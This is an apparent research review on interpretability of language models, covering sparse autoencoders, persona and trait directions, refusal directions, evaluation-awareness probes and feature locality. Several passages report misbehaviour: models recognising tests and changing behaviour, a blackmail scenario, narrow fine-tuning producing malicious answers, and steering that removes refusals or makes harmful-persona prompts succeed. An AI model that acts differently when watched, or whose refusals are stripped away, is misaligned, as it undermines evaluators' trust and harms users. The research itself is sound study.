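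Removing the dominant direction raised interpretability scores in five models and lowered them in two. To measure interpretability, one language model described each of the 100 most important features, and another used the description to predict where the feature would be active in new text. The score is the AUROC of these predictions, for which guessing gives 0.5. In Pythia-1.4B, it rose from 0.55 to 0.73, or from 0.67 to 0.74 when the describing and predicting models swapped roles. It also rose in GPT-2, the other two Pythia models tested and Qwen-2.5-7B. It fell from about 0.83 to 0.74 in Llama-3.1-8B and from about 0.80 to 0.76 in Gemma-2-2B.

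Llama's score may have fallen because a tile active only at the start marker is very easy to describe. If so, the ordinary SAE's high score partly reflected features an analyst would not want. For randomly chosen features, scores changed by at most about 0.03 in any model, so the repair did not make typical features easier to describe.

Delisle and Tan also used the features to change a model's behaviour. They took a sentence, switched its subject between singular and plural, and copied the values of five selected features from the changed sentence into the original. They counted the edit as a success if the model switched between "is" and "are", and did not switch when the copied values came from a sentence in which only another noun had changed. With features from the ordinary top 50, the success rate was zero in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B. With the repaired SAEs, it was 7%, 37.5%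 and 2% respectively. Excluding aligned features from the ordinary ranking gave similar rates of 9%, 32% and 4%. The rate was zero in Pythia-160M and about 64% in Gemma-2-2B whichever features they used.

### Alternatives to subtracting PC1

For someone who already has an SAE, excluding the features aligned with PC1 afterwards takes the least work. It makes the ranking reproducible but leaves the reconstruction unchanged, so it can't free up the active features that the SAE uses to represent PC1. The SAE uses many active features for this in Qwen-2.5-7B, but few in most of the other models.

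A second option is to penalise large coefficients. In the example with tilted features, the two features needed coefficients of 100 each, or 200 in total, while a single feature along PC1 needed only 100. A penalty on the total therefore favours the feature along PC1. When Delisle and Tan added a suitable penalty to TopK training in GPT-2, top-50 sharing rose from 6% to 95%, with almost no change in reconstruction or in the number of active features.

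However, the penalty does not separate the global signal from the local features. With the penalty, 73% of the top 50 features still had an intermediate alignment with PC1. The number of such features in GPT-2 grew from about 65 to 1,307, but they were now mostly the same across runs. The penalty can also be hard to tune. In a separate GPT-2 experiment with slightly different training settings, the same penalty left almost every feature inactive.

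SAEs with only an L1 penalty and no TopK limit shared at least 95% of their top 50 features in every model that Delisle and Tan tested, without any subtraction. Gerasimov and colleagues found that this stability came with lower explained variance. In GPT-2, their L1 SAE explained 83% of the variance and their TopK SAE 89%, with a similar number of active features. They also built a more stable TopK SAE by pooling the features from several runs, keeping those that reappeared most often and training briefly again. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE, but making it requires training several SAEs.

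Whitening is more thorough than subtracting PC1, because it gives every direction roughly equal variance. In *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, Sarawatula and Klindt (2025) whitened the activations of Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B before training SAEs on them. For TopK SAEs, whitening raised the accuracy of single-feature classifiers from 75% to 81% over 35 yes-or-no tasks, but lowered variance explained from 84% to 79%. Two tests of whether features separate one concept cleanly from another showed no significant change.

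SAEs with an L1 penalty improved on both of those tests. On one of them the score rose by 372%, but only from 0.02 to 0.10, which is still below the 0.14 that a TopK SAE scored without whitening.

In Delisle and Tan's experiments, subtracting PC1 changed the scores of single-feature classifiers by less than three points. The tasks were different, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that whitening helps classifiers by rebalancing the many smaller directions rather than by shrinking PC1. Sarawatula and Klindt warn that some of those smaller directions may be noise, which the SAE would use part of its capacity to represent.

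The simplest alternative is to filter out tokens with extremely large activations before training. Delisle and Tan compared this filtering with whitening and PC1 subtraction, using the version of the sparse autoencoder with 63 active features.

| Method | GPT-2, all tokens | GPT-2, ordinary tokens | Qwen-2.5-7B, all tokens | Qwen-2.5-7B, ordinary tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | 13.7 | 13.6 | 32.3 | 27.8 |
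| PC1 subtracted | 13.4 | 13.4 | 20.2 | 23.6 |
| Whitened | 13.4 | 13.4 | 19.6 | 22.8 |
| Extreme tokens filtered out | 7,687 | 13.4 | 25,329 | 34.3 |

*Unexplained variance outside PC1, in per cent, from Delisle and Tan. Values above 100 mean that the error is larger than the variance itself.*

Whitening and PC1 subtraction gave almost the same error outside PC1. Whitening reconstructed PC1 less accurately, so its total error in Qwen-2.5-7B was 2.4 times that of the ordinary SAE. But the language model's predictions were about as good with either method.

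In GPT-2, an SAE trained on filtered data works well on ordinary tokens but fails completely on the extreme tokens excluded from its training. Putting its output back into GPT-2 raised the prediction loss to 5.3 nats, compared with 4.1 for the other methods. Filtering can therefore work for studying features on ordinary tokens alone, but the extreme tokens need to keep their original activations when the SAE's output is fed back into the language model.

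## What would count as a behavioural state in a language model?

Researchers can label a fly's running from video, without looking at the brain recording. Nearly everything an observer can see of a language model is text, which the model also reads as input. An analyst who wants to subtract a state from the model's activations therefore has to show first that the state exists.

### Four tests

A condition of a language model resembles running in the fly if it passes four tests:

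1. Label: an observer can identify it without looking at activations.
2. Persistence: it lasts over many tokens.
3. Breadth: it involves many units and layers.
4. Influence: changing it alters many different behaviours.

The label test prevents circular reasoning, such as defining a state as high activity along some direction and then citing that activity as evidence of the state. Requiring persistence rules out responses to a single word. Breadth is awkward to measure in units of the residual stream, so it makes more sense to count the layers that carry the signal and the components that write or use it. Requiring influence rules out signals that an analyst can read but the model does not use. The signal has to influence several behaviours, since a direction that only makes a model decline requests controls one kind of output.

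| Candidate | Label | Persistence | Breadth | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant persona | Passes | Partial: depends heavily on the latest message | Passes for layers | Passes |
| Character traits | Passes | Some evidence, for hallucination | Mixed: few sources, many layers | Passes |
| Refusal | Passes | No test | Unclear: several directions | Fails: mainly one behaviour |
| Recognition of being tested | Mostly fails | No test | Varies by layer | Tested on one behaviour |
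| Step-by-step reasoning | Passes for reasoning as a whole, fails for its stages | Passes for stages | Little evidence | Tested on problem-solving |
| Language in use | Passes | Passes in the text | No test | No test |

*How six candidates fare. "No test" means that none of the studies described below ran one.*

### The default assistant persona

A language model first learns to continue all kinds of text, so it can write in the voice of many characters. Further training teaches it to write as a helpful AI assistant by default. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for this default character, or persona, in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

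The researchers chose 275 roles, such as gamer, oracle and consultant, and wrote five instructions for each. Each model answered 240 questions under every instruction, giving 1,200 answers per role. Another language model judged from the text alone whether each answer was fully, partly or not at all in character. For each role, the researchers averaged the middle-layer activations over the in-character answers to get a vector. They built a default vector from answers given with no instruction or with a neutral one such as "Respond as yourself".

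In a principal component analysis of the role vectors, four components covered 70% of the variance in Gemma, eight in Qwen and 19 in Llama. The first component (PC1) ran from characters such as ghosts and bards to evaluators and consultants, and the roles' positions along it correlated at more than 0.92 between any two models. The default persona lay almost at one end of PC1, but well inside the range of roles on the next nine components.

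The Assistant Axis itself is a difference between means:

axis = mean default activation − mean of the fully in-character role vectors

The difference vector's cosine with PC1 was above 0.71 at the middle layer and above 0.60 at every layer. Lu and colleagues recommend using the difference vector rather than PC1 for other models, because another model's PC1 may not capture this contrast.

This PC1 comes from averages over answers, so it is not the sink-dominated PC1 of raw activations. On 18,777 ordinary chat responses, the persona components together explained 19.4% to 33.6% of the activation variance. That range is closer to the 39% that behaviour explained in the fly's cells than to the share that a dominant direction explains in a language model. But the range is for several components combined, so the axis alone must explain less.

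The axis affects several behaviours. Lu and colleagues took 50 roles that the models normally play while describing themselves as AI, and steered the models away from the assistant end by adding a vector to their activations. All three models then claimed more often to be someone else. Qwen, playing a debugger, introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over ten years' experience. Steering towards the assistant end made the models harder to manipulate with prompts that assign them a harmful persona, which succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time without steering.

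A gentler intervention, activation capping, changes an activation h only when it falls too far from the assistant end:

h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

The vector v is the axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest value allowed along it. If τ is 5, the formula adds 2v when h · v is 3 and changes nothing when h · v is above 5. Lu and colleagues had to cap several layers at once to get a useful effect, with 8 of 64 layers capped in Qwen and 16 of 80 in Llama. The best settings cut harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering performance on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and emotional intelligence.

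Persistence is harder to establish. Lu and colleagues simulated 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four domains. The models stayed near the assistant end while helping with code or writing, but drifted away in therapy-like conversations and in discussions of AI consciousness. A numerical summary of each user message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position during its next reply, but only 10% of the variation in how far that position had moved since the previous reply. They conclude that the model's position depends more on the latest message than on where it was before.

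If so, the persona persists less on its own than running does in a fly. But the regression did not test the effect of the previous position directly. Successive messages in a conversation tend to be alike, so the latest message also partly predicts the model's position one turn earlier. A better test would send the same message in conversations where the model had reached different positions.

One of their case studies suggests some memory. A prompt gave Qwen the role of a broker of inside information, and it answered a series of unethical requests. Ordinary how-to questions then moved it back towards the assistant end over several turns, after which it refused to help obtain a fake passport in half of the reruns. But the original prompt remained in the conversation throughout, so the slow return could reflect the prompt's fading influence on each new reply.

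### Character traits

Researchers have found similar directions for single traits. In 2025, Chen and colleagues extracted "persona vectors" for evil, sycophancy, hallucination and four other traits in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, as described in *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026). *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) uses the same method. One instruction encourages a trait and another discourages it, and the vector is again a difference between means, taken over the response tokens. A reader or another model can judge the trait from the text, so traits pass the label test. Adding the vector strengthens the trait, and subtracting the vector weakens it.

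Some traits affect a model's behaviour across a wide range of contexts. When researchers train a model further on a narrow task such as writing insecure code, it can become malicious in conversations unrelated to code. One such model, when asked whom to invite to dinner, answered "Hitler", which it is very unlikely to have learned from the training examples. Beckmann and Butlin review evidence that this kind of training pushes the model along an "evil" direction that existed before the training.

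How broad a behavioural signal is depends on whether one counts the blocks that write it or the layers that carry it. *Steering at the Source* (2026) steered the outputs of individual attention and feed-forward blocks. Traits were amplified substantially only by steering the attention block at layer 14 in a Llama model and those at layers 19 and 20 in a Qwen model. From there, the trait's direction stayed stable through the final layer. As with massive activations, one or two blocks can write a signal that many later layers carry, so an analyst subtracting it from recorded activations has to account for all those layers.

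*Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) gives a test of persistence that needs only the text. The test records whether a behaviour occurred in each turn, then estimates the probability that it recurs in the turn after it occurs and the probability that it stays absent in the turn after it is absent. If turns are independent and a model hallucinates on 30% of them, these probabilities are 0.3 and 0.7, which sum to 1. If they are 0.6 and 0.8, the sum is 1.4 and the behaviour comes in runs. The paper reports such persistence for behaviours including hallucination.

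Runs can also arise without any internal state. Ten questions in a row about an obscure village would produce a run of errors even in a model that retained nothing from its earlier answers. The test therefore needs conversations in which each question's difficulty is independent of the previous question's.

### Refusal

A refusal is easy to recognise in a reply, but it looks more like a decision about that reply than a lasting condition. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) estimated a direction for each of 11 categories of refusal, including hate speech, missing information and requests that assume the model has a body. The cosine between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost perpendicular.

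Steering along any of these directions had much the same effect. The model refused more requests, both harmful and harmless, although the style of refusal differed. Removing the safety direction stopped most refusals on safety grounds, but the model still refused about 30% to 50% of requests in the other categories. Refusal therefore has no single direction and no clear effect on other behaviours. Joad and colleagues read the SAE features only at the token just before the reply, so their results don't show how long refusal lasts.

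*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes an even narrower signal. In Qwen3-1.7B, a classifier found a late-layer direction that separates answers admitting ignorance from wrong answers. The ten tokens this direction favoured most were all forms of "as", a common first word in the model's refusals. The direction therefore largely reflected the answer's opening word rather than the model's knowledge of its own limits.

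### Recognition of being tested

If a model behaved differently when it recognised a test, the test results would be misleading. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built a direction from 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair tells the model that it is talking to a real user, and the other tells it that it is talking to an AI evaluator. In each of six open models, this direction separated real user prompts from benchmark prompts with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer.

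The source of a prompt shows whether it is a test, but not whether the model has recognised it as one. The model's replies would be better evidence, but they rarely show recognition. Heidari and colleagues used another model to score replies to 1,000 prompts from an honesty benchmark, and it found no sign of recognition in at least 93.9% of each model's replies. Across prompts, the correlation between these scores and activations along the direction never exceeded 0.19. Because so many scores were zero, this result can't distinguish unspoken recognition from no recognition.

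Steering four of the models towards the evaluation end raised the score by between 0.2 and 1.5 points on a scale of 0 to 3. This is evidence that steering influences one behaviour, talking about being tested. A vector built from prompts that mention an evaluator might increase such talk without affecting anything else. Wider effects are plausible, because Sofroniew and colleagues had to study blackmail in an earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 after finding that the final version recognised the scenario as a test too readily to attempt it. However, the two versions may differ in other ways.

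In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) shows how easily researchers can mistake a property of the text for a state of the model. Devbunova trained a classifier on activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to separate benchmark questions from user requests, then used another model to rewrite some of the user requests as multiple-choice questions or structured problems.

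| Classifier's training data | Benchmark questions | Conversational test items | User requests | User requests in benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions and user requests | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 |
| All four kinds of prompt | 98.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 |

*Prompts classified as tests, in per cent, from Devbunova.*

The first classifier had learned to recognise the layout. Rewriting user requests in a formal academic tone but keeping their layout barely affected it. Subtracting its direction to remove "awareness of being tested" would mostly have removed a signal for multiple-choice questions.

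Training on all four kinds of prompt removes the correlation between a prompt's layout and its purpose. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) describes the outcome as a genuine signal of context, which may overstate the result. The conversational test items were opening lines from a single data set of dialogues, and the second classifier may have learned to recognise that data set. The claim would be more convincing if the classifier also worked on conversational tests from other sources.

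The same problem affects personas and traits to some extent. A model playing a pirate writes pirate words, so the average activation over its reply includes the effect of processing those words as input. A partial remedy is to measure activations on a token that is the same in every condition, such as the marker that opens the assistant's reply.

### Step-by-step reasoning and language

Anyone can tell from the text whether a model is working through a problem in steps. Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, looked for shorter states within that reasoning. They recorded the activation at the end of each sentence, compressed it to a short vector z, and fitted a model that switches between a few regimes:

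z_(t+1) = A_s z_t + b_s + noise

Each regime *s* has its own matrix A_s and offset b_s, which determine how the activation changes from one sentence to the next. The regimes correspond to recognisable stages of reasoning, but they fail the label test because finding them requires the activations.

The regimes do persist from one sentence to the next. In a version of Llama 8B trained for reasoning, the next sentence stayed in the same regime 82% of the time, compared with 70% in the base version. If these probabilities were constant, an average run would last 1/(1 − 0.82), or about 5.6 sentences, in the reasoning version and 3.3 in the base version. Despite the paper's title, the increase is not general. The figure rose only from 78% to 79% in one Qwen model and fell from 78% to 77% in another.

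The method could create some of this persistence, since its compression step places neighbouring sentences close together. But shuffling the sentences sharply reduced the persistence, and the differences between reasoning and base models remained when the researchers trained the compression step on sentences that were not neighbours.

Harrasse and colleagues shuffled the regime labels to test whether the regimes matter, and the fitted equation then predicted the next activation less well. This tests their description of the activations rather than the language model itself. More direct evidence comes from transplanting the reasoning dynamics into base models, which then solved more hard problems. It is unknown whether this would also alter tone, refusal or other behaviours. The main analysis used only one layer per model.

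The output language is perhaps the easiest candidate to label, and it usually stays the same throughout a reply. But a French reply contains French words throughout, so a lasting signal for French might only be a response to each word. One could check this by comparing activations on tokens that are the same in French and English replies, such as digits or computer code. If the signal is still there, one could change it to test whether it affects anything besides the choice of words.

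### Whose state is it?

In a conversation, a language model represents the user as well as its own persona. Beckmann and Butlin replayed a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B gradually comes to speak as a conscious being. They capped activations along the Assistant Axis only while the model was writing, which kept its replies near the assistant end. The activations on the user's messages hardly changed. They infer that the axis describes the user during the user's turn, and the model's own persona only during its replies.

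Emotions are represented slightly differently. Sofroniew and colleagues found one set of directions for whoever is speaking and another, nearly perpendicular, for the other party. Neither set is specific to the assistant. A "fear" vector monitored across a whole conversation would therefore measure the user's fear in some places and the assistant's in others.

Subtracting a behavioural state requires labelling every token with its speaker as well as the state, because a single persona vector subtracted from the whole conversation would remove information about the assistant from some tokens and about the user from the rest.

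### Persistence without a constant signal

If the persona is absent while the model processes the user's message, attention probably restores the persona for the next reply. A transformer keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens in the KV cache, and its attention heads use them to process each new token.

Beckmann and Butlin tested this by editing the cache without changing the text. After a conversation in which Qwen had taken on the conscious persona, they shifted the stored entries by about 15% along the Assistant Axis, at layers 32 to 47 and only for the assistant's tokens. They then asked the model ten times who it was. It called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time without the edit and a "language model" every time with it. On 12 other questions, the average score for the conscious persona fell from 5.5 to 2.1 on a scale of 0 to 9.

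This experiment was small and tested only one model and one persona. But the conversation text was the same in both conditions, so the difference must come from the stored activations. Sofroniew and colleagues give a similar account of emotion. They found no evidence that Claude Sonnet 4.5 maintains a constant signal for the assistant's emotional state, although it could track that state by attending to earlier tokens.

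A disposition can last for a whole conversation even if its signal is present at only some tokens. An analyst who looks only for a constant vector would miss it. Removing the vector from a running model at the current token would leave copies in the cache, and the model could use them to restore the vector at the next token.

### A real variable or a convenient label?

Part of the disagreement is about what "state" means. *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) calls language models "fundamentally stateless", because each request starts a new computation and chat services create continuity by resending the earlier conversation. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) argues that the KV cache is an exact internal state, because the cache and the next token together determine the model's next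 output.

These claims are compatible because the cache is a state while the model processes a conversation, and a service can delete it afterwards and rebuild it from the text. But the cache grows with the conversation because it stores separate entries for every token. A behavioural state, in the sense that running is one, would be far more compact, with a few numbers that capture what matters for many behaviours.

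There is a reasonable case that such variables exist. A single direction can change a model's identity, style and willingness to cause harm, and the cache experiment changed a persona without changing any of the text. Beckmann and Butlin go further and suggest that models may have a few stable persona regions, which they tend to enter and are hard to move out of. They cite two findings as partial evidence. Models trained on bad medical advice and models trained on extreme sports shifted in nearly the same "evil" direction, and a model that had become evil during a conversation was hard to change back.

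On the opposing view, "assistant mode" is a convenient name for a cluster of contexts, such as coding questions and requests for checklists, that call for similar replies. This view fits the strong influence of the latest message. It also fits Birch's argument that only the transcript and the model's weights connect one step of a conversation to the next, and that a lasting conversational partner is an illusion, though Beckmann and Butlin dispute this argument. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) likewise considers the evidence that models represent emotion concepts strong, but separates it from the claim that they have complete emotions.

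Steering alone can't show that a direction corresponds to a behavioural state. A direction that only represented "text typical of ghost stories" would also change a model's tone, name and claims about itself when added to its activations.

Correlations in ordinary conversations cannot establish that a language model has a behavioural state. Given the same text, the same model computes almost exactly the same activations, so its internal variables contain no information that the text lacks. Any behaviour that an internal variable predicts could, in principle, be predicted from the text. Two flies, by contrast, can receive the same stimulus and be in different states.

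An informative experiment would vary the early messages and keep the recent ones fixed. If a real variable carries the persona forward, the model's behaviour should depend on how it reached the present turn, a property called hysteresis. *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) observed hysteresis in an agent with an explicit mood variable maintained outside the language model. The agent's mood also recovered after hostile messages. A control version that recalculated its mood from scratch at each turn showed neither effect. Researchers could make the same comparison using a model's position along the Assistant Axis.

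Another experiment would push a model away from the assistant persona in several ways, such as a role prompt, an emotional conversation and further training, and then hold its position along the axis fixed. All of these methods should stop working if the axis is a real variable that produces the behaviour, but some should keep working if it is a label for similar contexts. Activation capping comes close to this experiment for role prompts, and it left roughly 40% of the harmful responses in place. Either those responses have other causes, or the cap was too mild to hold the variable fixed.

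## What makes a feature local in a language model?

A direction in a transformer's residual stream has no position, so we can't check whether a feature's parts are close together, as Schaffer and colleagues did for small groups of cells in a fly's brain. Counting the units that the direction involves doesn't help either, because the count depends on the stream's coordinates, which have no special status. For example, in a stream of four units, the formula for counting the cells in a fly's mode gives 4 for a feature that points along (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Rotating the coordinates can turn the same direction into (1, 0, 0, 0), for which the formula gives 1.

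Researchers use several substitutes for position. A feature can be local because it involves:

- few neurons in the feed-forward blocks
- few entries of a learned dictionary, such as an SAE's
- few tokens
- few layers or attention heads
- a small region of activation space, so that it describes only activations near a certain point.

These senses can conflict. The sink signal in Llama 2 7B is local in tokens but global in layers, since it appears in nearly 30 of them. A feature that tracks a document's subject could be a single dictionary entry yet stay active for hundreds of tokens.

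### A few neurons

Feed-forward neurons can be counted meaningfully because the block applies a nonlinear function to each one separately, so they can't be rotated freely. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how few of these neurons are needed for Llama 3.1 8B to make a verb agree with its subject. The model has about 459,000 of them, 14,336 in each of 32 layers.

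After "The secretaries near the cars", the model should prefer "have" to "has". The researchers used four sentence patterns and paired each sentence with a counterpart whose subject had the other number. They scored every neuron by

score = (activation on the sentence − activation on the counterpart) × gradient

The gradient measures how strongly the neuron affects the gap between the two verbs' scores. The highest-scoring neurons on 300 training pairs formed a circuit, which the researchers tested on 40 other pairs. They replaced all the remaining neurons' activations with averages and calculated

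faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_all − m_none)

Here m is the gap between the right and wrong verbs' scores, measured with real activations kept in only the circuit, in no neurons, or in every neuron. A perfect circuit scores 1. Replacing the circuit's activations with their averages, while keeping everything else, should remove the preference for the right verb.

About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect results on both tests. Circuits built from SAE features were similar in size. Circuits built from the feed-forward blocks' outputs, whose coordinates are as arbitrary as the residual stream's, were about 100 times larger.

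The scoring formula also subtracts a neuron's activation on one sentence from its activation on the other, so a neuron that is equally active on both scores zero. A state that affects both sentences equally therefore cancels out and doesn't need to be estimated. But the result doesn't depend on pairing. When Arora and colleagues discarded the counterpart sentences and measured activations from zero, circuits made of neurons were still smaller than those made of the other options.

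They also traced how the chat version of the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. From the circuit's 257 neurons, they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activity of any group except "state" changed the model's top answer. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capitals of other states. For most of 50 similar questions, scaling a single neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state. The groups look tidier than the full circuit because they picked the neurons by hand, but the single neuron's effect doesn't depend on how they sorted the others.

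Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025), in *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, looked for neurons that help Llama 3 8B predict words in broader grammatical categories, namely nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. They used sentence fragments where the next word had the same part of speech in the original and in all ten continuations by another model. In each layer, they selected the neurons that contributed most often to each category, then used a chi-squared test to discard neurons whose counts merely reflected how common the categories were. On new fragments, a classifier could predict the next word's part of speech based on which of these neurons were among the top contributors.

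These grammar neurons are specialised, but they occur in all 32 layers. The evidence for them is weaker than for the agreement circuit, because the classifier's inputs were contributions to the model's own prediction and so already depended partly on the answer. The researchers did compare disabling the key neurons with disabling random ones, to check whether any set of neurons would have the same effect.

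### Modules for whole domains

Neurons can also specialise in a broad kind of task. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) used a similar paired method on 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. The tasks covered the domains of language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, the researchers took the most important 0.1% of feed-forward neurons. These sets overlapped by 12.9% on average for tasks in the same domain and by 3.0% for tasks in different domains.

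They then disabled each task's neurons and measured accuracy on every other task.

| Domain of the disabled neurons | Tasks in the same domain | Tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | under 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

*Fall in accuracy, in per cent, from Han and colleagues.*

Shared vocabulary could confound this result, since social tasks mention people and physical tasks mention objects. But GPT-2, which represents such words but can't solve the reasoning tasks, separated language from everything else without separating the three kinds of reasoning. The relationship between domain and overlap also remained after controlling directly for prompt similarity. The pattern held for thresholds from 0.05% to 5% and for three ways of disabling neurons.

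The separation is only partial. Two random sets of 0.1% of neurons would overlap by at most about 0.1%, but the domains overlapped by 3.0%, so some neurons matter for many kinds of task. The modules are not small, since 0.1% of the neurons in Llama 3 8B would be about 460, and all six models were larger. The three kinds of reasoning used mostly different neurons in the same middle and late layers, so an analysis of only which layers were important would have missed the specialisation.

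### Tokens, layers and heads

SAE features vary widely in how long they last. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) measured how far activations remained shifted along a feature's direction after the feature became active. In Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, the shift faded more slowly in real documents than in sequences of sentences taken from different documents. The slower fading therefore depends on context that continues across a document's sentences.

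They then trained an SAE that learns a persistence λ for each feature:

new state = λ × old state + (1 − λ) × current activation

At a λ of 0.9, half of the state fades in about seven tokens, and at 0.99 it takes about 69. This decay rate resembles the time constant that Schaffer and colleagues fitted separately to each fly cell. Most features were fast, and a few were slow. The slowest features predicted the current subject of the text nearly as well as features chosen using subject labels. A slow feature is local in the dictionary but stays active across many tokens, so it might be better to treat it as a candidate for the global state than as a local feature.

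Slow features can also stay active after the text that triggered them has ended. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) joined a biology question, a letter by Darwin, an encyclopedia article and a mathematics question into one sequence. Most features switched at the boundaries, but some persisted into later, unrelated text.

There is less evidence for features confined to a few heads. In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) recorded the size of each attention head's output over 100 generated tokens. For every pair of heads, they estimated redundancy (the information that either head provides alone) and synergy (the information available only from both together). Synergy dominated in the middle layers and redundancy in the early and late ones. The redundant connections also formed more distinct clusters, a pattern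 typical of specialised processing.

Disabling the most synergistic heads changed the models' output more than disabling heads in random order, and the pattern emerged only during training. These results suggest where specialised groups of heads might be but do not identify a feature in any of them. The measures also used the raw size of each head's output, so a broad signal that raised the outputs of many heads together would count as redundancy.

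### A region of activation space

All the searches so far look for units or directions that mean the same thing everywhere. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, instead divided the activation space of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B into regions, each with its own directions. Within region *k*, an activation is

x = μₖ + Wₖz + noise

The centroid μₖ is the middle of the region, the ten columns of Wₖ are its local directions, and z gives the position along them. The researchers fitted 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions to 100 million activations at each of two layers per model.

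Some regions are narrow, such as one in Llama that contains uses of the word "National", where local directions separate sports leagues from government committees. Other regions are broad, such as one for film and fiction genres, where one direction leads towards fantasy and another towards television comedy. A direction learned in the "National" region may have no meaning in the genre region.

Subtracting the centroid is a local version of global signal subtraction, because it removes what nearby activations share rather than what all activations share. The removed part can contain useful information. The centroids alone did as well in Gemma as the full method on a test of whether a method can isolate and change the continent, country or language associated with an entity. But on multiple-choice questions, where the relevant variable is the position of the answer, using only the centroids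 cut accuracy from 80% to 39%. Keeping only the local part would presumably lose much of the information about countries but preserve the information about answer positions.

Shafran and colleagues judged 96% of their decomposition interpretable, weighted by the size of each part, compared with 29% for SAEs. People judged whether an activation's neighbours within a region shared a concept, whereas a language model judged whether an SAE feature's existing description fitted the context. Because these procedures differed, the causal tests are better evidence. In the tests on continents, the regions scored 86% in Gemma and 82% in Llama, compared with 72% and 71% for SAEs.

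### Does the dictionary change with the state?

A search for local features after subtraction usually relies on the model

x = gs + Df

Here g is the state's direction and s is its current value. The columns of D are the feature directions, and f lists how active each feature is. Subtracting gs leaves Df, so the same dictionary D describes the remainder in every state. The state may still change how often a feature is active, because that affects f but not D.

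The network might instead follow

x = gs + D(s)f

Subtracting gs now leaves D(s)f, whose directions still depend on the state. Suppose a feature with variance 1 points along (1, 0) in state A and along (0, 1) in state B. A dictionary fitted in A explains all the remaining variance in A and none in B. A dictionary fitted to both needs two entries, each active in only one state. Even an analyst who knew g and s exactly would report two specialised features, although the network has one feature whose direction changes with the state.

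To test for such a change, an analyst can fit features in state A and calculate

transfer = (variance in B explained by A's features) / (variance in B explained by B's features)

both on held-out data. A fixed dictionary should give a value near 1 if the same features are active in both states. The comparable figure for running and stillness in the fly was about 75%.

A dominant PC1 shared by both states can distort this ratio in a language model. It would keep transfer close to 1 even if the small features changed, so it is better to count only the variance outside PC1, as Delisle and Tan do. The ratio can also be distorted if an SAE's encoder fails in a new state while the SAE's directions are still right. Keeping D fixed and refitting f in state B distinguishes encoder failure from wrong directions.

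Unusual text is another possible cause of a low value. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) found that in Llama 3.1 8B, inputs with typos activated extra SAE features and unfamiliar inputs often had larger reconstruction errors. According to *Priors in Time* (2025), SAEs assume a roughly constant number of active features, so they can fail where context makes activations denser. The text in the two states should therefore be as similar as possible.

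A high value can be misleading too. If two features swapped directions between states, they would still span the same plane, and transfer would be 1. Similarly, *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026) reports that directions for a digit often stop working when the next-higher digit changes, but that the whole set approximately rotates within a shared low-dimensional space. Explained variance can also be high when the features are wrong. In artificial data with 3,200 known features, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that one type of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but closely matched only three of the features. The analyst therefore also has to compare individual directions and check what each one responds to.

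### Moving a dictionary from a base model to a chat model

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) ran the closest large-scale equivalent of this test in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*. For each of three models, they trained SAEs on the middle layers of the base version, which is trained only to continue text, and of the chat version made from it, then tested each SAE on the other version.

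| Activations from | SAE trained on the same version | SAE trained on the other version | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base | 68.1 | 52.6 | 77 |
| Mistral-7B, chat | 69.2 | 60.9 | 88 |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B, base | 74.4 | 69.9 | 94 |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B, chat | 76.1 | 59.2 | 78 |

*Variance explained on ordinary text without extreme tokens, and the ratio of the two, in per cent. Variance figures from Kissane and colleagues.*

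The ratios are similar to the fly's or higher, though the SAEs did not always use the same number of active features. Predictions worsened even less. Mistral's chat model had a loss of 1.70 on this text, which rose to 1.78 with its own SAE and 1.80 with the base model's SAE.

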